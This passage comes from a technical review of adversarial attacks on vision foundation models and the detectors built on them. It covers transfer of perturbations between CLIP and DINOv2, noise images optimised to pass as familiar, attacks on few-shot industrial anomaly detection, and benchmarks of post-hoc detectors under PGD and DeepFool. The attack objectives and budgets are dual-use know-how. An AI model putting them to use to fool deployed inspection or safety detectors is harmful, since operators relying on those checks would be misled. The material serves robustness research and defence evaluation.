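Inkawhich and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that different training methods produce partly aligned features. This is plausible, but alignment alone would not explain why DINOv2 perturbations work much better on SWAG than SWAG perturbations do on DINOv2. The uncertainty matters little to an attacker, who can combine surrogate models and so depend less on guessing the right one. Attacks using two CLIP models and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 together left 2.5% of the labels correct on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and 4.9% on SWAG, for both classifiers.

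Later work found much weaker transfer at smaller budgets. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked 18 frozen backbones trained without labels, including DINO and all four sizes of DINOv2. Their objective is almost the same, but they first subtract the average embedding $\mu$ of a set of training images:

$$\min_\delta\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\big)$$

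Some backbones give all image embeddings a large shared component, which makes even unrelated images look similar. Subtracting the average embedding removes that component and leaves the differences between images.

Pulfer and colleagues fixed the root-mean-square change at about 2.55 brightness levels out of 255, about a sixth of the change made by an attack that moves every value by 16 levels. When the attacker had the model's weights, displacing the class token cut the accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-S on a classification task with everyday photographs from 96.3% to 7.9%. Displacing the patch embeddings cut it to 0.1%, and attacking the classifier directly cut it to 0.0%. The attacks rarely transferred between backbones, and the transfers followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between sizes of the same model, but not guaranteed.

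The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Inkawhich and colleagues used a larger budget, randomly resized inputs and ensembles, all of which help transfer, yet their SWAG perturbations had little effect on DINOv2. A preliminary comparison in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) falls between the two. Perturbations computed on CLIP succeeded in 82% of cases on CLIP itself, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. These rates are averages, and *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular image will transfer, so an attacker with only one attempt faces a real risk of failure.

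### Does fine-tuning hide the backbone?

Pulfer and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a backbone protects it from perturbations computed on the public weights. They compared full fine-tuning on ImageNet with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights in place and trains small additional matrices. MAE and MSN are two other self-supervised ViTs. The table gives the accuracy on attacked images from ten easy ImageNet classes:

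| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gives almost no protection, while full fine-tuning stops most of the attack. However, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that also attacks models through their public backbones, reports nearly white-box success regardless of how the target was tuned. This conflict is unresolved, but differences in budget or in the amount of fine-tuning could explain it. Any protection from full fine-tuning would come from making the attacker's public copy inaccurate. Fort's fully fine-tuned ViT failed at 1/255 once the attacker had its actual weights.

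### Newer backbones and processed images

Newer backbones show little sign of resisting attacks on their embeddings better when the attacker has the weights. With a budget of only 3/255, Belousov and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier on DINOv2 ViT-S/14 from 94.9% to zero. That attack used the classifier's own loss, but pushing embeddings away was just as effective where the task depends on similarity. In a test of finding photographs of the same building, it reduced mean average precision, which measures how well the system ranks the right pictures, from 84.5% to 0.5%.

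They attacked SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, as the frozen encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Pushing SigLIP's embeddings away at 3/255 lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 77.1% to 51.8%. A version of the attack that randomly transforms blocks of the image during the search lowered it to 32.7%. The damage is smaller than for DINOv2, but the tasks differ too much for this to be evidence that SigLIP is more robust.

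DINOv2 did better than CLIP in one study of detectors for AI-generated images, *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026). A 14-step white-box attack at 8/255 fooled the DINOv2-based detector on 62% of images and the CLIP-based one on all of them. DINOv2's advantage may be partly due to the small number of steps, since a 50-step attack at 3/255 left Belousov and colleagues' DINOv2 classifier with no correct answers.

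Adversarial perturbations are sensitive to image processing, which Belousov and colleagues use as a defence. Before the image reaches the backbone, they reduce each colour channel to a few brightness levels, pass each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, and blur the result. With three levels per channel, accuracy rose from zero to 89.0% under PGD and from 0.4% to 79.6% under the attack that transforms blocks of the image. On clean images it fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. They report that the defence also holds against an attacker who knows about the processing. The defence's effect on OOD detection is unknown. Blurring could make near-OOD images harder to detect, since they may differ from ID images in the very details it removes.

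### Noise images that pass as familiar

For the OOD→ID attack, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph. The attacker needs CLIP and the name of one ID class, but no images of it and no other class names. With $h(x)$ for the embedding of an image in the space that CLIP shares with text, and $t_y$ for the embedding of "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name, the attacker solves

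$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,t_y\big)-\lambda\,\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the noise towards the class. The second, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25, pushes it away from its starting point, which is not strictly necessary but helps the result transfer. The search took 500 steps on LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 together and produced 1,000 images. The images have some visible structure, but a person would not recognise the class in them.

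In this experiment the AUROC compares noise images with clean ID images, so a low value means success for the attacker:

| Task | Target | Labelled as the chosen class | AUROC | Noise images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | LAION ViT-H/14, white-box | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| OxfordPets | OpenAI ViT-L/14, transfer | 77.8% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | LAION ViT-H/14, white-box | 100% | 0% | 100% |
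| 20 ImageNet classes | OpenAI ViT-L/14, transfer | 94.0% | 71.6% | 82.6% |

In the white-box case, practically every noise image scores as more familiar than practically every real pet photograph. This is possible because the MCM score depends on how much closer an image is to one class name than to the others. An attacker can optimise noise for a single name, whereas a photograph of a Siamese cat also somewhat resembles other breeds.

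The AUROC of 79.6% understates how well the transferred attack on OxfordPets works. The detector still ranks about four in five pairs correctly, but a threshold that accepts 95% of clean pet images also accepts 69.4% of the noise images. The same model and threshold accept at most 9.6% of natural OOD images. Most noise images score lower than a typical pet photograph but higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of pet photographs, so they pass the threshold.

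Anyone who looks at the images can easily notice noise. An attacker who must hide the manipulation would start from a natural OOD photograph and keep the perturbation small, as Fort did. Inkawhich and colleagues left that to future work, so their results don't show how well a photograph of a toaster, for example, could pass as a cat when the attacker has only a surrogate model.

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) achieved a similar effect with white images containing a few coloured dots. The attack starts from a blank white canvas, repeatedly changes one colour value of one pixel at random, and keeps the change if it increases the image's similarity to a chosen class. It needs only the similarity score for each attempt, not the model's weights or gradients, and is allowed 50,000 attempts per image. On an open version of CLIP, 94.1% of the resulting images matched the chosen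 ImageNet class better than any of the other 999, after changes to 0.29% of the colour values. Their average similarity to the class name was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. The same number of random dots had almost no effect.

The method also works on DINOv3, where the target is the average embedding of a class's images. The success rate was 96.5% for ViT-S, 85.8% for ViT-B and 72.5% for ViT-L. Larger models may be more robust, or they may need more than 50,000 attempts. Gupta and colleagues tested matching, not an OOD detector. Still, the median similarity on ViT-B was 0.64, slightly above the 0.61 for real photographs, so a detector that accepted images by their similarity to a class average would probably accept many of the dotted canvases. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published attack on an OOD detector built on DINOv3.

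Unlike the noise images of 2023, the dotted canvases hardly transfer between models. Canvases made for CLIP matched the chosen class on DINOv3 in 0.6% of cases, and those made for DINOv3 matched it on CLIP in 0.2%. Even between two CLIP models with different patch sizes, the rate was about 1%. Gupta and colleagues optimised each picture on a single model without random transformations, which probably explains much of the difference from the noise images. Mild JPEG compression or a small crop destroyed most of the effect, so an attacker would need to know how the target system processes an image before embedding it.

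## Nearest-neighbour anomaly detection on frozen DINOv2 features

The nearest-neighbour system that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked took votes from the closest stored images and ignored how close they were. Industrial inspection uses a nearest-neighbour detector that relies on the distance itself to find scratches, dents or missing parts in photographs of products. Operators rarely have examples of every possible defect, so they give the detector only images of normal products. These are the ID images, and images of defective products are OOD. A defective product usually looks normal almost everywhere, so the detector compares individual patches instead of whole images.

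*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) built such a detector on a frozen DINOv2. With a single normal image per product, it reached an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec-AD, which covers fifteen kinds of objects and textures, and 87.4% on VisA, which has twelve kinds of objects and more complex scenes. *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) attacked this detector. Their 2026 revision, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, adds a stronger attack and two defences.

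### How the detector scores an image

Khan and Krawczyk resized images so that the shorter side has 448 pixels. A square image consists of 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and ViT-S/14, the smallest DINOv2 model, turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers. The detector stores the patch vectors of the normal images in a memory $M$. Four square images supply 4,096 vectors, or fewer if the software first removes the background. For products that can appear at any angle, such as screws, the detector also stores the patch vectors of seven rotated versions of each image.

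For each patch vector $p$ of a new image, the detector finds the most similar vector in the memory and records the cosine distance to it:

$$d(p,m)=1-\frac{p\cdot m}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert},\qquad s(p)=\min_{m\in M}d(p,m)$$

The OOD score of the whole image is the mean over the set $T$ of the 1% of patches with the largest distances, which is about ten patches out of 1,024:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}s(p_j)$$

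Averaging the distances over all patches would hide a small scratch, while the largest distance depends too much on a single patch, especially when the memory is small. With one normal image and 448-pixel inputs, Damm and colleagues got an AUROC of 96.5% on MVTec-AD by averaging the largest 1% of distances, compared with 95.0% for the maximum. On VisA, the AUROCs were 85.6% and 82.4%.

PatchCore, an older detector of the same type, smooths at a different step. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), it averages each patch's distance over its nine nearest stored vectors, which reduces the effect of any one unrepresentative vector, and then takes the maximum over patches.

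The memory does not store where on the product each patch came from. If a cable has two blue wires instead of three different ones, every patch still resembles some stored patch, and Damm and colleagues' detector has an AUROC of 50.2% for this defect, no better than chance. An attacker can exploit this, because a defective patch passes if it resembles any part of a normal product.

### Why the nearest neighbour misleads a gradient attack

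The distance to the nearest stored vector has a gradient everywhere except where two stored vectors tie for nearest. For a detector that scores by this distance, Khan and Krawczyk therefore overstate the problem when they write, in the first version of their paper, that nearest-neighbour search precludes computing gradients directly. The gradient is difficult to use in an attack because it depends on only one stored vector, which can change at every step.

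Suppose two stored vectors lie on a line at positions 0 and 1, and a normal patch lies at 0.45, slightly to the side of the line. The attacker wants to increase the patch's distance to its nearest stored vector. That vector is the one at 0, so the gradient points almost straight along the line towards 1. Once the patch passes 0.5, the vector at 1 becomes the nearest and the gradient reverses. An attack that follows these gradients moves the patch back and forth around the midpoint, at a distance of about 0.5, although moving it sideways would take it away from both vectors. Each gradient has a small sideways part, but PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value, and in most pixels the larger, alternating part determines that sign. After 20 steps the distance may have hardly grown, so the detector appears robust.

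Lowering the distance of a defective patch is easier. For every stored vector $m$,

$$s(p)\le d(p,m)$$

so the attacker can pick one stored vector and approach it without caring which vector is nearest along the way. At the level of the whole image, the difficulty is reversed. An attacker who wants a normal image rejected needs only ten patches with large distances, anywhere in the image. To get a defective image accepted, the attacker must lower all the patches that stand out, since as soon as ten of them drop, the next highest take their place in $T$. Both kinds of attack therefore meet a score whose active parts keep changing, at one level or the other.

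There was some evidence that plain nearest-neighbour methods are robust to adversarial examples, and *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) suggested that a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features could keep this robustness and be fairly accurate. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) then used a stronger gradient-based attack on three nearest-neighbour defences, and concluded that all three can appear "falsely robust" when evaluated with a weaker one.

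### A small network that predicts the distance

In their revised version, Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network $h$ that takes a patch's embedding and predicts its distance, so that $h(p)\approx s(p)$. Searching the memory gives the correct distance for any patch, so in principle training $h$ needs no labelled defects. Because $h$ is smooth, its gradient reflects how the distance changes across a neighbourhood rather than just the position of one stored vector. In the example with two vectors, the opposing movements along the line largely cancel, and the sideways direction remains.

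The attack runs PGD through $h$ and the backbone together, and the original detector, which does not use $h$, then scores the finished image. Any fall in AUROC is therefore a real failure of the detector, but a small fall could mean only that $h$ predicts the distance poorly in the region the attack has reached.

Attacks using differentiable approximations had already worked against nearest-neighbour classifiers. *AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trained a differentiable network to imitate the classifier's output and found smaller successful perturbations than earlier attacks had. *ASK* (2021) replaced the classifier's expected error with a differentiable approximation.

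PatchCore's average over nine neighbours should also make the raw gradient steadier, because eight of the nine terms stay the same when one neighbour changes. If it does, PatchCore would be easier to test than AnomalyDINO with an ordinary attack, so a lower attacked AUROC would not prove that PatchCore is less robust.

### The one-step attack of the first version

Khan and Krawczyk's original attack was much cruder. They trained a linear classifier on the patch embeddings to tell defective from normal patches, using the defect locations marked in the datasets. They then used FGSM to take a single step of 8/255 to increase the classifier's average error over all patches. With four normal images per product, the detector's AUROC fell from 97.6% to 59.7% on MVTec-AD and from 91.2% to 52.2% on VisA.

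More normal images improved clean detection but not detection under this attack. On VisA, going from one normal image to sixteen raised the clean AUROC from 85.7% to 93.8%, while the AUROC under attack stayed between 52% and 53%.

An AUROC of 52% is surprisingly high for an attack that altered both normal and defective images. At the same budget, attacks in both directions left the ViTs of Azizmalayeri and colleagues with AUROCs close to 0%. The difference is probably due to the average over patches. Damm and colleagues note that 97.3% of pixels in the MVTec-AD test images and 99.5% in the VisA test images are normal. Even in a defective image, most terms of the attacker's objective therefore reward making normal patches look defective. This raises the image's score when the attacker should be lowering it. If normal and defective images both end up with high scores, the AUROC is near 50%.

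The weakness of this attack also affects a proposed safeguard. Khan and Krawczyk converted the OOD score into a probability of a defect using Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $A$ and $B$ on labelled images:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A\,S(x)+B)}},\qquad H=-\hat p\log\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

They used 20% of the test images for the fit. With four normal images per product, FGSM raised the average entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.10 to 0.51 on MVTec-AD and from 0.32 to 0.65 on VisA. They propose using high entropy as a sign of an attack.

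Entropy adds no information to the score, however, because $H$ depends on the image only through $S(x)$. It peaks at 0.69 when the defect probability is 50% and falls to 0.06 when the probability is 1% or 99%. Flagging high entropy therefore means flagging scores in a middle band. FGSM left many images in that band, but an attacker who moves the score past it gets a wrong decision with low entropy. The conversion is still useful on clean images. On MVTec-AD with four normal images, it cut the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency from 46 percentage points to 5.

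### Two defences that leave the backbone frozen

At test time, one defence in the revised version shifts each of $K$ copies of the image by a random number of pixels, passes them through DINOv2 and takes the median of the results. A ViT divides every image along the same fixed grid, so a shift of a few pixels changes which part of the perturbation falls into which patch. A perturbation tuned to one alignment may lose much of its effect. If it still works on a minority of the copies, those copies have little influence on the median.

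The other defence is a small correction network $r$ between the backbone and the memory. It learns to turn the embedding of a perturbed patch back into the clean one:

$$r\big(f(x+\delta)_j\big)\approx f(x)_j$$

where $f(x)_j$ is the embedding of patch $j$. The training pairs come only from the few normal images. Khan and Krawczyk perturbed these with PGD, using the distance-predicting network, and also added random noise to make four further versions of each image. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, or about 7.7/255, so its typical size is close to the attack budget.

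Defect detection depends mostly on the correction network, while the median over shifted copies mainly helps to locate the defects. With a single shifted copy, the system processes 102.9 images per second, 1.2 times slower than the undefended detector, and its image-level AUROC remains above that of PatchGuard, an anomaly detector trained on perturbed inputs. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies, though a system could process them in parallel.

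Since $r$ is trained only on normal images, its training covers attacks that make normal patches look defective, but not attacks that make defective patches look normal. To undo an attack of the second kind, $r$ would have to restore an unfamiliar scratch or dent that the perturbation had hidden. Even without an attacker, $r$ could pull the embedding of a real defect towards the normal embeddings it was trained on, making the defect harder to detect.

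### Scores with four normal images

The clean results show little sign of such harm on MVTec-AD but some on VisA. The table gives image-level AUROCs with four normal images per product and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The values without defences come from the first version, which did not include MPDD, a defect-detection dataset of metal-part photographs.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | FGSM, no defence | Clean, both defences | PGD-20, both defences |
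|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.6% | 59.7% | 97.7% | 76.2% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 52.2% | 89.5% | 61.8% |
| MPDD | – | – | 76.3% | 59.4% |

PGD-20 is the 20-step attack on the distance-predicting network. On MVTec-AD, the defended detector misranks about 2 in 100 pairs of images without an attack and about 24 in 100 under PGD-20. On VisA and MPDD, it misranks about 40 in 100 under the same attack. MPDD's AUROC drops less, by 17 points, but this isn't evidence that the detector is more robust there. MPDD is hard even without an attack, with clean AUROCs of 57% and 59% on two of its six products.

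The FGSM and PGD-20 columns do not measure how much the defences help, because the attacks differ. With one normal image on VisA, AUROC is 52.8% for the undefended detector under FGSM and 51.6% for the defended detector under PGD-20. The preprocessing also differs slightly between the two versions of the paper. Comparing only these two numbers could wrongly suggest that the defences achieve nothing, while testing the defended detector with FGSM alone could overstate its robustness.

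The average for MVTec-AD also hides a wide range. Five of its fifteen categories are textures, and the defended detector does far better on these than on objects:

| MVTec-AD category | Clean, both defences | PGD-20, both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Leather | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Grid | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Carpet | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Tile | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Wood | 99.1% | 79.3% |
| Pill | 97.9% | 58.4% |
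| Transistor | 94.3% | 57.9% |
| Hazelnut | 99.8% | 54.0% |
| Screw | 87.3% | 24.1% |

Under attack, the mean AUROC is 94.9% for the five textures and 66.8% for the ten objects. One plausible reason is that leather looks much the same everywhere, so four images give the memory and the correction network thousands of examples of nearly the same patch, whereas four images of screws contain far fewer examples of any one part of the thread. On attacked screw images, the detector gives a normal image a higher anomaly score than a defective one about three times in four. Across all three datasets, the defended AUROC is below 50% in six of 33 categories.

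With the defences in place, extra normal images do help under attack, at least on MVTec-AD:

| Normal images per product | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 57.4% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| 8 | 82.6% | 62.0% | 60.8% |

These are AUROCs under PGD-20 with both defences. The correction network trains on the same images that fill the memory, so each additional image improves both the network and the memory. On VisA, however, the gain almost stops after four images, and objects such as the macaroni stay below 50% even with eight.

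The attack also makes the defended detector worse at locating defects. Khan and Krawczyk measure this by per-region overlap (PRO), which is how much of each defective area the detector covers, with large and small areas weighted equally. With four normal images, the attack lowers PRO from 91.9% to 64.4% on MVTec-AD and from 91.3% to 72.1% on VisA. On transistors PRO falls to 19.4%, so an inspector relying on the detector's map would usually look in the wrong place.

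### An attacker who knows about the defences

PGD-20 targets the distance-predicting network and does not account for the two defences, the random shifts and the correction network. The 76.2% AUROC on MVTec-AD is therefore for an attacker who has the backbone's weights but does not adapt to either defence. In principle, an adaptive attack could target both. The correction network is differentiable, so an attacker who has it can include it in the gradient computation. The attacker can handle random shifts by optimising the average score over many shifts, much as Inkawhich and colleagues randomly resized images to make their perturbations transfer.

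The PGD-20 results do not show how much further an attacker who knows the defences could lower the AUROC. This attacker can use every perturbation available to one who doesn't know them, so the best adaptive perturbation must do at least as much damage. An adaptive attack that did no more damage than PGD-20 would still not prove that the defences work, because the longer chain of computations and the random shifts might have prevented its search from finding a stronger perturbation. This is a serious possibility, since some earlier nearest-neighbour defences appeared robust until someone attacked them properly.

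Longer searches from several random starting points would reduce that doubt, as would keeping the most damaging perturbation that any attack found for each image, since a defence has to withstand all of them. Until then, the defended AUROCs are upper bounds. The defences also do not guarantee that smaller or different perturbations will fail.

Khan and Krawczyk report much higher AUROCs for attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to pixel values, here to 64/255, rather than the change to each value. Under these attacks, the defended detector's AUROC is 93.6% on MVTec-AD, 84.3% on VisA and 73.3% on MPDD. They attribute the difference to the weaker attack and do not claim any special robustness to $\ell_2$ perturbations.

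The two budgets are very far apart. A 448 × 448 colour image has 602,112 values. If the attacker spreads the $\ell_2$ budget evenly, each value changes by

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{602{,}112}}\approx 0.08$$

brightness levels out of 255, about a hundredth of the 8 levels that the main attack allows. Concentrating the budget would change 4,096 values by one level each, which is 0.7% of the image. Measured against such a small budget, the loss of 4 points on MVTec-AD and 5 on VisA is noticeable, since both defences were active.

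### Does a larger backbone make the detector more robust?

Khan and Krawczyk also ran the defended detector with larger DINOv2 models, on MVTec-AD with four normal images and PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Backbone | Parameters | Embedding size | Attacked AUROC | Attacked PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 22 million | 384 | 76.2% | 64.4% |
| ViT-B/14 | 86 million | 768 | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 1,024 | 69.8% | 46.1% |

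The smallest model is the most robust by both measures. The paper's text gives this model a lead of 6 to 13 points in image-level AUROC, but the values in the table give leads of 6.4 and 8.2 points. ViT-L/14 scores slightly higher than ViT-B/14, so AUROC doesn't fall steadily with model size.

Khan and Krawczyk suggest that larger backbones amplify small input changes as these pass through more layers. Their comparison cannot confirm this because they tested the whole defended system, including the correction network. For the larger models, this network has to learn vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers instead of 384, from the same four normal images. They widened the network to match and left all other settings unchanged. If the correction works less well in higher dimensions, the larger models would score lower even if their embeddings moved no further under attack.

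ViT-S/14 also has an advantage on clean MVTec-AD images, where Damm and colleagues found it was the best DINOv2 model. Larger models were slightly better on VisA, which has more complex scenes. The differences on clean images were small, so they probably don't account for the whole gap of 6 to 8 points. Running the comparison on VisA as well would show whether the small model keeps its lead without that advantage.

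A direct test of the amplification theory would leave out the defences and measure how far the same budget can move each backbone's patch embeddings, relative to the usual distance between normal and defective patches. Evidence from other attacks does not suggest that larger models are generally more vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues' dotted canvases, for example, matched their target class less often on larger DINOv3 models, although the limit on attempts may explain this. The result is still useful to an operator who wants to run this particular defended detector on products like those in MVTec-AD, because the smallest backbone is the fastest of the three and the larger ones are no more robust.

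## Post-hoc detectors facing images built to fool the classifier

If a detector installed to catch unfamiliar images also reliably rejected images altered to fool the classifier, it would protect the classifier from those attacks without a separate defense.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* proposed using the Mahalanobis distance to detect both kinds of input in 2018. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the detector was meant to flag adversarial images as well as house numbers and other unfamiliar photographs. The networks were a DenseNet and a ResNet, both convolutional, since the vision transformer appeared two years later.

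The attacked AUROCs below compare altered ID images with clean ones. Both groups show the same kinds of objects, so a detector that responded only to content would have an AUROC of about 50%. A value well above 50% means the detector responds to some trace of the attack.

### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests 16 post-hoc detectors on images that fool the classifier. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet-1k, the paper uses both a ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image.

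The four attacks were FGSM, PGD, masked PGD and DeepFool. FGSM and PGD had budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Masked PGD can change one square region of the image by any amount, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. PGD fooled the classifiers on at least 99.8% of images and DeepFool on all of them, while FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 59%.

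The results table of Lorenz and colleagues lists the same values for Swin-T as for the ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, down to the second decimal. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves the study without usable results for a transformer. These are the AUROCs on ResNet-50 for seven of the detectors:

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.1% | 22.2% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
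| Energy | 0.1% | 10.6% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| GEN | 0.2% | 12.4% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| ViM | 5.2% | 24.5% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| k-NN | 55.7% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 51.0% | 73.3% | 65.1% |

GEN is a generalised entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. ViM combines the logits with the residual of the embedding.

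Under PGD, the energy detector ranks practically every attacked image as more familiar than every clean one. This follows from the attacker's objective. With a temperature of 1, the loss that PGD increases is

$$-\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{a_j} - a_y = -S_{\text{energy}}(x) - a_y$$

An attacker can increase the classifier's cross-entropy loss by lowering the logit of the true class, $a_y$, or by lowering the energy score. Raising the logit of a wrong class lowers the energy, so an attack aimed only at the classifier can also make the detector score the image as more in-distribution.

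Suppose a cat photograph has a logit of 10 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", with all others negligible. Its energy is about −10. PGD continues after the label has changed and might reach 2 for "cat" and 20 for "dog", for an energy of −20. DeepFool stops as soon as "dog" overtakes "cat", perhaps at 7.1 for "dog" and 7.0 for "cat". The energy is then about −7.7, so the detector rates the image as slightly less familiar than the original. This pattern matches the energy detector's results of 0.1% under PGD and 63.8% under DeepFool.

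The plain Mahalanobis distance has the opposite pattern, detecting PGD almost perfectly but DeepFool no better than chance. A plausible reason is that a long PGD search pushes the embedding far past the ID data of the wrong class, while DeepFool leaves it close to the boundary between two classes. Lorenz and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions each decision depended on, and found that DeepFool changed these maps very little for many images.

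They conclude that only the two Mahalanobis detectors partly resist FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on ResNet-50, and they cite earlier work that attributes this resistance to the covariance matrix. The table does not support that conclusion for FGSM, where the energy detector scores higher than either Mahalanobis version. The covariance matrix is the same under DeepFool, so it can't fully explain the resistance.

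An attacker can choose the attack, so a detector should be judged by its lowest value in each row. By this standard, none of the 16 detectors exceeds 51% on ResNet-50. The relative Mahalanobis distance did better on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC stayed between 74.7% and 81.0% under all four attacks, while that of the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 50.6% to 84.2%.

### Four levels of testing

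Lorenz and colleagues point out that standard OOD benchmarks leave out adversarial images, and they propose four levels of evaluation. The first calls for strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them, which rules out relying on FGSM. The second calls for models larger than ResNet-18 and datasets larger than CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet-1k.

At the third level, designers should have a defence strategy against the attack and expect attackers to work around it, for example by replacing a step that has no useful gradient with a differentiable approximation. At the fourth level, they should keep attacking their own method until it fails, using adaptive attacks or OOD→ID attacks. Lorenz and colleagues ask for at least the first level, even from designers with no interest in adversarial robustness.

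On this scale, their own experiments reach the second level, because none of their attackers took the detector into account. The 99.95% for the Mahalanobis distance under PGD therefore shows that an ordinary attack leaves a trace in the embedding, but not that an attacker would find the trace hard to remove.

### Ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran a larger comparison, testing 15 existing post-hoc detectors and a new one of their own on four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, RegNet (a newer convolutional network), ViT-B/16 (an ordinary vision transformer) and Swin-T. Their ten attacks include FGSM, several versions of PGD, a masked attack, and Square, which uses only the classifier's outputs. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W) search for the smallest change that alters the label. Most of the others have a budget of 4/255.

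The first number in each table cell is the AUROC on natural OOD images, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups with equal weight. The second is the mean AUROC over the ten attacks.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63 / 59.64 | 87.13 / 61.40 | 79.78 / 58.43 | 81.53 / 59.99 |
| Energy | 82.68 / 54.60 | 92.09 / 70.29 | 70.70 / 59.57 | 77.27 / 59.40 |
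| GEN | 83.31 / 55.50 | 92.83 / 70.16 | 83.82 / 61.99 | 84.97 / 65.43 |
| k-NN | 80.64 / 57.96 | 90.33 / 58.88 | 82.46 / 54.96 | 80.49 / 59.24 |
| ViM | 82.38 / 56.57 | 90.24 / 59.83 | 84.93 / 55.24 | 84.22 / 63.47 |
| CADRef | 87.96 / 58.70 | 89.96 / 58.92 | 85.19 / 56.81 | 85.36 / 62.64 |
| PRO | 81.00 / 60.39 | 89.80 / 71.09 | 81.94 / 59.44 | 82.63 / 63.21 |
| TriScore | 80.02 / 62.11 | 89.28 / 72.04 | 80.00 / 63.11 | 81.37 / 65.91 |

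CADRef measures how far an embedding's features deviate from those of the predicted class. The two numbers in each cell come from different tasks, so the gap between them measures how much less a detector responds to attacked images than to unfamiliar ones. In Fort's attacks on the OOD score, the gap was a drop in performance on a fixed set of images.

The vision transformer has no consistent advantage. On ViT-B/16, k-NN has an AUROC of 82.46% on natural OOD images but only 54.96% on attacked ones, three points lower than on ResNet-50. GEN does better on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 under attack but much worse than on RegNet. Averaged over the 15 existing detectors, the attacked AUROC is highest on RegNet (61.5%) and lowest on ResNet-50 (55.6%), both convolutional networks, with Swin-T (59.6%) and ViT-B/16 (57.2%) in between.

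The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because RegNet is also the most accurate of the four models. It correctly labels 85% of a sample of 2,000 ImageNet images, compared with 80% for ViT-B/16 and 76% for ResNet-50. All four are ImageNet classifiers, so the results also do not show how the same detectors would perform on frozen CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings.

### Good OOD detectors that miss attacks

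On ViT-B/16, CADRef and ViM are the two best of the 15 existing detectors on natural OOD images, but they rank ninth and eleventh on attacked ones. Energy rises from eleventh to second. On ResNet-50, PRO, k-NN and MSP are the three weakest on natural OOD images but rank first, fourth and second on attacked ones.

The rank correlation between the detectors' order on natural OOD images and their order on attacked images, calculated from Gursoy and Mansard's tables, is −0.05 on ResNet-50 and 0.19 on ViT-B/16. It is higher on RegNet (0.63) and Swin-T (0.72), partly because a few detectors do poorly on both tasks with those models. A detector can even do better on attacked images than on natural OOD images. With Swin-T, DICE, which removes the less important weights from the classifier's last layer, has an AUROC of 65.2% on attacked images and 54.5% on natural OOD images.

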